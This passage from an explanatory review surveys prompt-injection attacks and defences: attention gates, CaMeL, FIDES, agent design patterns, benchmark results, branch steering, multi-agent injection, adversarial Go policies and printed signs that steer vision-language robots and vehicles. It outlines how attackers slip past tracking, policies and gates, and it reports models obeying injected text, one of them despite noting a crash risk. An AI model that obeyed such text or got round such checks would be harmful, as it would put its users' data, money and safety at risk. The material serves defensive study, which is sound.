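A moderate reduction made attacks less successful and helped the agent complete more of its own tasks, because the agent wasted less effort on injected tasks. Stronger reductions stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent then failed most of its own tasks.

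The last row is the researchers' own design, also called Heads of Security. The parallel attention operations in each layer are called heads, and different heads do different jobs. Some help the model follow instructions, while others copy or retrieve information. The design gives each head its own gates. If cⱼ is the source category of token j, the attention weight becomes

aᵢⱼ = γ(cᵢ, cⱼ) exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ γ(cᵢ, cₖ) exp(sᵢₖ)

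where γ is a learned number between 0 and 1 and the sum runs over all positions that token i can attend to. Suppose a head gives equal scores to the user's request and an injected one, and its gates are 1 for trusted text and 0.01 for untrusted text. The user's request then gets 99 per cent of the weight. Another head can keep its gate for untrusted text open, so the model can still read the document.

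Training changes only these gates, or 18,432 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B and 46,080 in Llama 3.3 70B. It uses the same kind of examples as SecAlign, which teaches a model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to injected ones. SecAlign adjusts hundreds of millions of weights in Llama, and this had side effects. When a prompt contained worked examples before the real question, the SecAlign version often answered one of the examples. On a maths test with a single worked example, the SecAlign version scored 2 per cent, while the version with gates scored 93 per cent, about the same as the original model. Shilov and colleagues suggest that with so few numbers to adjust, the model is less able to learn accidental features of the training data.

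Most attention heads learned to give less weight to untrusted text, but a minority learned to give it more. The researchers suspected that this minority helps detect attacks, so they tested the model with only the minority's gates active. It reported 28 per cent of injected instructions to the user, compared with 11 per cent for the original model. With all the gates active, the model rarely obeyed the injections but reported only 3 per cent of them.

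The gates also changed how the model represented the source of text. Shilov and colleagues used the role probes of Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, which estimate from a model's hidden states which role a token seems to have. In the original GPT-OSS-20B, the probes often did not classify tool output as tool output. With the gates, they classified it correctly much more often, and injected commands looked less like the user's words. This is evidence that gates can reduce the confusion between roles even when the model still receives one sequence of tokens.

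### Attacks designed to beat the gates

Shilov and colleagues tested the gates with RL-Hammer, a method that trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when they succeed. The strongest attacker succeeded 97 per cent of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, 85 per cent against the version with SecAlign and 10 per cent against the version with gates. For Llama 3.3 70B, the corresponding rates were 99, 82 and 1 per cent. An attacker trained on GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer OpenAI model, succeeded against it 36 per cent of the time.

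The rates may be low partly because the attackers were poorly trained. The one trained against GPT-OSS-20B with gates succeeded in only 3.2 per cent of its training attempts, so it received few rewards to learn from. An attacker trained against SecAlign did better against the gates than the one trained to beat them. Attackers trained with a better method might find attacks that these missed.

The results were less encouraging in a test with full access to the model's weights. Over 50 rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a search method to attack the gates. The method optimised a separate string of 120 tokens for each attack. To succeed in half the cases, it needed about three times as much computation against the gates as against the original model or SecAlign. With the full computing budget on one benchmark, it found a working string in 90 per cent of cases against the gates and 95 per cent against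 the original model.

Tripling the attacker's computing bill is a modest gain, since computing power keeps getting cheaper. But attackers don't always have access to the weights, and the gates did much better against those who could only observe the model's responses. The design therefore weakens but does not refute premise 4 of the shared-channel argument, that an attacker can search for a phrasing that works.

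The gates also interfere when a user wants the model to follow instructions in the data it reads. In AgentDyn tests with no attacks, Llama 3.3 70B solved 34 per cent of the tasks without the gates and 18 per cent with them. Shilov and colleagues say that strict separation suits content that the user wants the model to treat only as data, and that the gates cannot decide which instructions a user has authorised. A learned gate can let the model read a document while ignoring its commands, but an agent installing software needs to follow some of those commands.

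### Separate encoders and masked decisions

The impossibility theorem of Pant and colleagues does not apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders (networks that turn text into vectors) joined by a restricted interface. The protection this design gives depends on what can pass through the interface.

Suppose one network reads a CV and can send a second network only the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the candidate has a relevant degree. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible messages, and a designer could check what the second network does with each of them. If none of them makes it send an email, no sentence in the CV can make it send one. The interface limits what an attack can achieve, but the candidate might still trick the first network into reporting a degree he does not have.

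This works only if the designer knows in advance what the second network needs to know. A translator needs to pass on the whole text, and nobody can check every possible letter. The second network would have to interpret messages unlike any in its training, including some that an attacker chose. Premises 3 and 4 would then apply again, even though instructions and data entered through separate networks.

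The theorem also does not apply to models with hard masks, which completely block attention from certain positions. A designer could block untrusted text only where the model makes particular decisions, since a model that blocked it everywhere would be useless for reading documents. For example, the model might choose a tool based only on the user's request, and read the untrusted text only when it fills in the details. An instruction hidden in an invoice could not then turn a request for a summary into a payment. But if the user had asked the model to pay the invoice, the instruction could still change the account number.

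Masks of this kind suit tasks in which the user's request determines what the agent should do. They fail when the right tool depends on a manual or website the agent has not yet read. Whether a network can escape the dilemma therefore depends largely on the task. If a designer can specify in advance which decisions the data may influence, the network can enforce that limit without evaluating the text. Otherwise, something has to interpret the data and decide how far to follow it.

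### Training with labels from the start

All these designs add labels or gates to models that had already learned language without them. Wu et al. and Zhang et al. both suggest building source labels into pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, but leave this to future work. Labelling text during pretraining might avoid the kind of damage that ASIDE did to GPT-OSS-20B, because the model would learn to read, reason and use tools with labelled text from the start.

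Zverev and colleagues point out that learning a completely separate embedding for every data token would be difficult in practice because text collected from the web does not come with labels for instructions and data. Separate embeddings would also double the size of the embedding table. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, with about 128,000 vocabulary entries of 4,096 numbers each, that would add roughly 525 million weights. Using a fixed rotation or a short list of offsets avoids this increase but still requires labels.

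A developer could label all web text as data and introduce the instruction label only later, when teaching the model to follow requests, in the hope that the model would obey only text with that label. But web pages contain many questions followed by answers and requests followed by replies. A model trained to predict them would learn that an answer usually follows a question in data, and prompt injection exploits the resulting habit of answering. Later training would have to suppress that habit for data while preserving it for instructions, again from a finite number of examples.

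## Separating instructions and data outside the model

Labels and gates inside a network make a model less likely to obey planted text, but whether it obeys still depends on a trained component that an attacker can probe. Other designs are based on the assumption that any model that reads untrusted text may follow instructions in it. They use ordinary software to control which text each model receives and what effects its output can have.

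### Limiting what a confused model can do

Willison judges whether an agent is dangerous by checking for three features, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal private data, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. The way to send information out is often easy to overlook, because an agent that can load an image from a web address can put stolen data in the address. GitHub's official connector for AI agents combined all three features, because it could read issues filed by strangers, open private code, and publish changes.

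Willison warns that users can also create this combination themselves by connecting tools from different makers, and that no vendor can prevent this.

His test covers only data theft, but an agent with no private data can still delete files or run commands. David C recommends that designers follow a broader rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the agent that answered Cline's bug reports would have had only the privileges of a stranger with a GitHub account, so a planted sentence could not have made it run commands.

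The rule is simple, but an assistant that has read one email from outside could no longer send or delete anything for its user until it started again with an empty context. The designs that follow try to avoid this restriction, mostly by letting one model keep its privileges and never showing it the untrusted text.

### Two models instead of one

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a pattern that Willison proposed in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as "$email-summary-1". The privileged model can use that name to have the software display or send the output, but never receives the output itself. An injected command therefore reaches only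 the quarantined model, which has no tools to carry it out.

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, found that the quarantined model in this pattern can still return a false value, which the privileged model will use without seeing it. Their system, CaMeL (2025), keeps the two models but adds software that tracks where every value came from.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user tells a CaMeL agent, "Send the report to the address in Anna's last email." The privileged model receives this sentence and a description of the available tools. Before anyone opens the email, it writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python. Simplified, the program might read:

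```
email   = get_last_email(sender="Anna")
address = quarantined_model("Find the address for the report",
                            email, output=EmailAddress)
report  = get_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, then runs these lines in order. It fetches the email and gives it to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address. As it goes, the interpreter attaches a record to each value:

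| Value | Where it came from | Can an outsider have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program | The user's request | No |
| email | The user's inbox | Yes |
| address | The email, through the quarantined model | Yes |
| report | The user's own files | No, but it is private |

These records note a value's source and who may read it. They are called capabilities, like the keys that Hardy proposed to solve the confused deputy problem.

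Now suppose Anna's email quotes a message from a stranger, who has hidden two instructions in it. The first, to forward the whole inbox to him, fails because the program has no line that forwards the inbox and the stranger cannot add one. The second, to give his address as the destination for the report, may well work on the quarantined model. If it does, the program would send him the report, because his address has the right form.

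A policy on the last line prevents this by requiring the user's approval before the agent emails anyone the user doesn't already trust. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from an email, and the address is not among the user's known contacts, so the interpreter pauses and prompts the user for approval.

The same thing happens if Anna really has asked for the report to go to her new accountant. The two addresses have the same origin, and the interpreter's records don't distinguish them. The user has to decide, perhaps after calling Anna.

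Splitting the work between two models can also improve privacy. Willison points out that the quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that supplies the privileged model would then never see the user's email.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives its planning model more freedom by letting it choose one action at a time. FIDES puts two labels on every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

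When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is untrusted if either piece was. The people who may read it are those who could read both:

readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

FIDES then enforces two kinds of policy. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. Data may leave through a channel only if everyone at the other end is allowed to read it:

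readers(channel) ⊆ readers(data)

In the example with Anna's email, a designer could require a trusted recipient but allow the body of the message to contain untrusted text.

If the planner read an untrusted email, its whole conversation would become untrusted and the first policy would block most later actions. FIDES therefore hides such text in a variable, as in the two-model pattern. To get information about the text, the planner can query a quarantined model that may return only a restricted answer. A yes or no carries one bit and a choice from eight options carries three, which is too little to contain an instruction. For example, the planner can check whether any recent email requests a meeting. If the answer is yes, a quarantined model extracts the details into a variable and the planner creates the calendar entry. A stranger's email can still cause a false entry, but it cannot make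 the planner search the user's files.

### Patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents that can do less, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns:

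| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
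| Two models | A privileged model handles the quarantined model's output unseen | Falsify that output |
| Code, then execute | The model first writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values in the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Affect the first step, such as a database search |

A fixed plan can still leave an assistant open to attack. If a user asks an assistant to reply to an email, hidden text in that email may make the assistant look up confidential information and encode it in the reply using invisible characters. An assistant that commits to two harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them, could move sensitive files to a public drive. As in return-oriented programming, the attacker uses only abilities that the system already has.

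The recruiter's software from earlier sections shows another limit. With map-reduce, a model would read each CV separately and return a score, so the hidden sentence could not change other candidates' scores or trigger any email. It could still raise the score of the candidate who wrote it, which is the harm the recruiter cares about most.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Testers plant attacks in the data the agent reads, each with a goal such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing tasks with these goals gives 629 or 949 attack cases, depending on the release. The two main scores are the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes.

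The version of the CaMeL paper that Willison read in April 2025 stated that the system "effectively solves" this benchmark. Others have since rerun the published code. In the rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The design proposed in *SecureClaw* completed 59 and stopped almost every attack. *Kairos* (2026) likewise found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks.

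Some of this loss comes from the model inside CaMeL. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined runs with MiniMax-M2.7 and found that in many of them the agent had carried out neither the attack nor the user's task. In some, the model wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not execute. An agent that stops working cannot carry out an injected attack, whatever its design, so these reruns probably exaggerate both how well CaMeL protects against injection and how much it reduces task completion.

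Policies also reduce the number of tasks a system can complete. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its policy checks switched on. Operators can't leave the checks off, because then nothing would check the address in a request like the one about Anna's email.

Costa and colleagues published figures for FIDES with and without policies, using GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policies suffered 152 successful attacks. FIDES suffered 21 without policies and none with them. The percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack was:

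| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text in variables lets an agent complete many of the tasks that an ordinary agent fails under the policies, except in travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, up from 41 per cent. A better model can't recover every lost task, because the right actions sometimes depend on the content of the data. This is true of over 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES blocks by design.

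The perfect security score is partly due to how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company deploying an agent doesn't know the attacks in advance and has to guess which fields an attacker could reach.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes attacks that can succeed when the labels or policies miss something. The attacks imitate the punctuation that separates fields, so that text in an untrusted field appears to belong to a trusted one. They succeeded 23.1 per cent of the time against CaMeL with its normal tracking and policies, but never in its strict mode, which also tracks how conditions in the program affect later values. Complete policies are much harder to define outside a test, according to the paper.

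### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL suits tools with clear names and purposes, such as "send email". An agent that operates a computer through its screen mostly clicks and types, and it normally looks at the screen before each action. CaMeL's planner can't do that, because the screen may show untrusted content, which the planner isn't allowed to see.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs in advance with branches for situations that might arise, such as a missing button or a cookie notice. A quarantined model looks at the screen to determine which branch applies. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

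The design reportedly kept up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance. That figure is for 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, with a task counted as solved if any of five plans worked. With one plan per task, the figure was 28 per cent. The larger figure assumes there is a way to pick out the plan that works.

An attacker can't add a step to such a program but can influence which branch it takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The program has a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and is taken to the attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the screen image against the page's code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but attacks got past both checks. A policy for clicks is hard to write because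 a click may close a notice or approve a payment, depending on where it lands.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes fixing in advance which websites and tools each branch may use. If a task needs a security-critical value that no authorised source can supply, the agent asks the user for it before starting.

### Agents that instruct other agents

Developers increasingly build systems in which one agent delegates work to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a system can be insecure even when every agent runs CaMeL.

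A system of three agents was asked to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, had it summarised, and put the summary in a message to a third agent, which handled notifications. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated this text as untrusted. The third received it in a message from the coordinator, which it treated as its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added the email to its program.

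The fix resembles a parameterised query. One agent now sends another a message and, separately, a set of named values. The interpreter does not allow anything derived from a tool's output in the message, and the receiving agent's privileged model has no access to the values.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, using five models and 949 attack cases per model. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran it separately, and none with the repaired version. Much of the 12.9 per cent came from GPT-4.1, against which 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeded. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test cannot show any benefit for that model. The attacks were not adapted to the defences.

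The loss of usefulness was smaller for stronger models. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The repair lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Most failures occurred because the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool returned its result, when the program could no longer change.

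These designs address injected text but not other dangers in such systems. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested the two-model pattern and three other defences against users with harmful aims, compromised agents and agents that collude. None of the four defences worked against all three threats.

### What the guarantee covers

The strongest property these designs can offer is noninterference, which means that nothing an untrusted party supplies can change what a protected part of the system does. If s is the user's request, u is the untrusted text and A is the protected behaviour, then

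A(s, u) = A(s, u′) for every u and u′

This condition is stricter than Pant and colleagues' Semantic-Faithful Control, which requires equal behaviour only for texts with the same meaning. It is also easier to achieve. CaMeL's program satisfies the equation because the model that writes the program never receives u, so an attacker cannot change the program by rephrasing u.

The guarantee covers less once the program is running. If no branch in the program depends on untrusted data, the choice and order of tool calls are also fixed. If a branch does, an attacker may be able to choose among the paths already written. The attacker may also be able to change any value that a policy does not protect.

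Even this limited protection requires CaMeL to track data dependencies correctly, and Garby and colleagues found a flaw in its tracking. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the customer's secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that removes the mark never runs, so CaMeL does not record that the mark depends on the balance. A later line can then reveal that the balance is high. An attacker who can't influence the program would have trouble exploiting this flaw.

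Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved noninterference for every program written in it. The proof allows some leakage through programs that never finish, and a designer can lift the protection for a particular value with an explicit command. The proof checker Lean verified the theorems, which cover the actual interpreter that runs the agent. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The theorems guarantee that the software tracks labels correctly, but not that the operator's policies forbid everything harmful.

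For secrets, FIDES enforces a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It stops the agent from sending secret data directly to anyone not permitted to read it, but an observer might still infer something about the data from the actions the agent chooses. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would forbid nearly every outward action once the agent had read anything secret.

No version of the guarantee ensures that what the user reads is true. An attacker can use an email to instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the system will deliver that summary to the user. As with the false kettle review, the attacker has supplied bad information without gaining control over any action.

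The guarantee is also of little use when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in its data. Foerster and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES both struggle when untrusted data specifies the steps. Li and colleagues tested several defences for GPT-4o agents on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, and found that under attack the agents completed far fewer tasks with any of the defences than without one. *Kairos* describes a defence that enforces limits where the agent's actions reach outside systems, and reports a better balance between security and usefulness on the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, and without attacks the agent completed 51.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 53.3 per cent for the undefended agent. During attacks, however, it completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. On another benchmark, attacks optimised against the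 defence succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time.

Someone also has to write the policies. Copty and colleagues note that the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES are relative to rules written in advance, and ask where those rules come from. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its owner never deployed it to do. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble writing such rules himself and is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to write them.

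When a policy doesn't determine whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user, who may have approved fifty harmless requests that day and may approve the next one without reading it. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. A stricter policy produces more approval requests, so beyond some point it may make the system less safe.

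Step 5 of the shared-channel argument, that nobody can eliminate injection in systems of this kind, therefore needs a qualification. It may well be true of the model, since the quarantined model in CaMeL takes in instructions and data as one sequence and is as easy to confuse as any other. But when the user's request determines what actions the system should take, a designer can stop injected text from adding others by changing how software connects the models, without changing the models themselves.

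### Adoption

Google has published the code for CaMeL, and Microsoft has published the code for FIDES and a tutorial. David C's guidance refers developers to the CaMeL paper and the six patterns. Public accounts of commercial agents mostly describe less strict measures, such as Anthropic's filter for dangerous actions and the closing of data-leak routes by vendors after the incidents Willison collected. With these measures, the model that chooses the agent's actions can still read the attacker's text.

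## Whether other kinds of AI would avoid the weakness

According to step 6 of the shared-channel argument, only a different architecture could eliminate injection. CaMeL, FIDES and the networks with labelled tokens all still use a language model that reads the outsider's text. Many other AI systems don't take instructions in words, so we can use them to see how much of the problem remains without a shared channel.

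An outsider who controls part of a system's input can cause three kinds of failure. He can get the system to obey him, as when a sentence hidden in a CV makes a model recommend the candidate. He can make it misperceive something, as when a sticker on a road sign makes it misread the sign. Or he can supply false information, such as a false kettle review, that the system reads correctly and acts on. Obedience is usually the most useful to him, because the other two failures affect only choices the system already makes as part of its task.

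### Cameras that read licence plates

Schneier gives the example of a traffic camera run by a general-purpose model that processes both images and text. Someone could hold up a sign worded to make the model ignore a certain licence plate and then forget the sign. He suggests that a narrower vision model that can only read plates might be a better choice.

Text on a sign cannot make a license plate reader take an action, because the model can only output plate numbers. If plates have seven characters, each a letter or a digit, the model has 36⁷, or about 78 billion, possible outputs. At worst, a sign can make it report a wrong number or miss a plate.

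An attacker can still bring about that kind of error with an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that a trained network gets it wrong. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. The simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If an attacker changes every number by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by

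ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each weight is 0.01 in size and ε is 0.004 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The score then rises by 6. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this multiplies the odds by about 400. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.02. Deep networks are more complicated, but a similar calculation often works on them.

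*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that some image classifiers match or surpass people on ordinary pictures, but even the best remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. Training on such examples helps somewhat but takes a lot of computing power. The attacks also work on physical objects. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which patterns placed on stop signs fooled classifiers. The adversarial suffixes that make language models comply with forbidden requests are a similar attack in text.

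A plate reader can also act on false information. If a driver fits a copy of someone else's plate, the camera reads it correctly and the wrong person gets the fine. Schneier's suggestion therefore only prevents a system from obeying instructions in its data, but that is a substantial gain. A plate reader can't delete the camera's records, while a general-purpose model with access to them might do so if it read an instruction on a sign.

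### Go programs that lose to weak players

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. A Go program has a fixed objective, winning, and receives only moves from its opponent. A move cannot instruct the program to lose, and the opponent cannot give it false information because both players see the whole board. The program can therefore fail only by misjudging the position.

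Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind on points, and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this and trained the adversary again. This time it learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. The ring attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, it lost 72 per cent of games. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and human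 amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned to use the ring attack, and it also worked on other superhuman programs.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developers had already tried one, starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting version never lost to the original adversary, but after further training against this version, the adversary won 92 per cent of games. That extra training used only 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence.

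For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues put KataGo and an adversary through nine rounds of training, with each learning to beat the other's latest version. KataGo ended up able to beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but not new ones:

| KataGo's training | Attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
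| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Luring KataGo into giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 search steps. The third repair replaced its network with a transformer, in case the original design was at fault, but the ring attack beat the new version too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never learn to handle certain shapes.

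The researchers chose Go because it should have been an easy case to defend. The programs are far better than any human, the rules allow few moves, and beginners can learn to avoid the ring attack. The defences did help, since attackers won less often when KataGo searched deeply. But Go is still strong evidence that training leaves gaps and that attackers can search for them (premises 3 and 4 of the shared-channel argument), even in systems without a shared channel. The attacks made KataGo lose games but never changed its aim of winning.

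### Planners with a built-in objective

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposes replacing language models with systems that plan. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build them, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). LeCun argues that an agent that cannot predict the consequences of its actions may be dangerous.

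In the design that LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, presents, a perception network turns sensor data x into a description of the current state, s₀. A world model W then predicts how each possible action a would change that state:

s₀ = P(x),  sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ)

The planner searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, which in simplified form is

C(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

Here C measures how far the final state is from the goal, and G is a guardrail, a cost that rises when a predicted state is unsafe. LeCun (2023) describes guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", a claim about safety in general rather than injected text.

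However, the design does offer a defence against obeying instructions found in the input. Suppose a household robot has to clear a table, and a guest has left a note on it telling the robot to throw the plates out of the window. C counts the dishes still on the table, and G assigns a very high cost to falling objects. The perception network represents the note as a piece of paper that the robot may have to move. The words on it don't change either cost, so the robot has no reason to follow them.

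Whether a robot would avoid the weakness depends on how it receives its task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a "configurator" that is given a task and sets up the other modules for it, including the cost module. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says of AI systems that people will "still tell them what to work on". Some of his group's robot planners receive a target state and compare it with the states they predict. A picture of a cup on a shelf can serve as a target state, but a picture can't express "cancel the order unless it has already shipped". For tasks like that, some trained component has to turn words into costs.

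If this component receives only the user's words, a stranger can't use it to set the task. CaMeL protects its planning model in the same way. But if the user wants the robot to assemble a wardrobe by following the manual, the component has to read the manual, so the manual's author can influence the costs. The guardrails would still apply and, if they work, the author could not make the robot do anything they forbid.

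Another objection is that they may not work. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes two kinds of cost in LeCun's architecture. One is hard-wired and cannot change through training, and the other is a trained "critic" that predicts the hard-wired cost's future values. A speed limit for a robot's arm is easy to hard-wire because a sensor can measure speed. "Do not hurt anyone" is much harder because the robot has to recognise people and predict what would hurt them. Even if the rule cannot change, it won't protect a person whom the network applying it fails to recognise. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the architecture could lead to controllable AI only if someone solves a hard technical problem in the hard-wired cost.

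Planning can also magnify a world model's errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a planner may choose actions that lead to situations unlike those the model was trained on, and the model's predictions are inaccurate there. Suppose that 1,000 plans all have a true score of 10, where lower is better, and that the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, typically about 6.8, which is the plan whose score the model underestimates most. An attacker who can alter the scene can make such errors larger and choose where they occur. The paper proposes further training on the planner's mistakes and on deliberately disturbed examples, much as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo.

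KataGo is the closest we have to a test of how LeCun's proposal would hold up under attack. It plans by search toward a fixed objective, and its world model is perfect because the exact rules of Go are programmed into it. Attackers still beat it by exploiting flaws in its learned judgement of positions. A robot would also have to learn its world model, which would give an attacker more to exploit.

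*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes an attack on world models that generate video from a text prompt and some starting images. One of these models, Cosmos-Predict2.5, processes images in a purely visual form, so an attacker can't inject a command by writing it in a picture. The researchers instead altered the images so that a harmless prompt produced nearly the same internal state as a dangerous prompt with the original images. This let them control the video through the images alone. LeCun does not want world models to generate video, so the attack may not carry over to his design. But it shows that an attacker who can control a model's misperception precisely enough can get the same result as if the model had followed the attacker's command.

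### Signs that steer robots and vehicles

Engineers have begun to use vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, to control robots and vehicles. One reason is that these models can apply common sense to situations for which there is little training data. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether printed signs could mislead such systems. They used software to search for effective wording and colours, then measured how often OpenAI's GPT-4o made the choice the attacker wanted:

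| Task | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71% |
| Drone looking for a particular police car | 0% | 91% |
| Driving system choosing its next move | 2% | 82% |
| Small robot car with an obstacle ahead | 4% | 88% |

The first three results are for images that the search had not used. The last is for photographs from a real robot car, with a printed sign on the obstacle telling the car to go ahead. GPT-4o wrote in its explanation that the car might crash, but the model's decision was still to go ahead because of the sign.

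Burbano and colleagues say such attacks are impossible against simpler vision networks that don't process language. This is true of a sign that gives an order, but two of their signs gave false information instead. One said a cluttered roof was safe to land on, and the other labelled a civilian car as a police car. A machine that can read is therefore vulnerable to false statements as well as orders.

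Samarakoon and colleagues separated the effects of different kinds of text more carefully. They photographed a robot's workspace with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note on the table, and asked three models which item the arm should pick up and where to put it. Over 5,670 trials, including those with a neutral note, the 20 hostile notes succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent against Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. These models are well behind those of late 2026, and no arm moved, so the rates are weak evidence about current robots.

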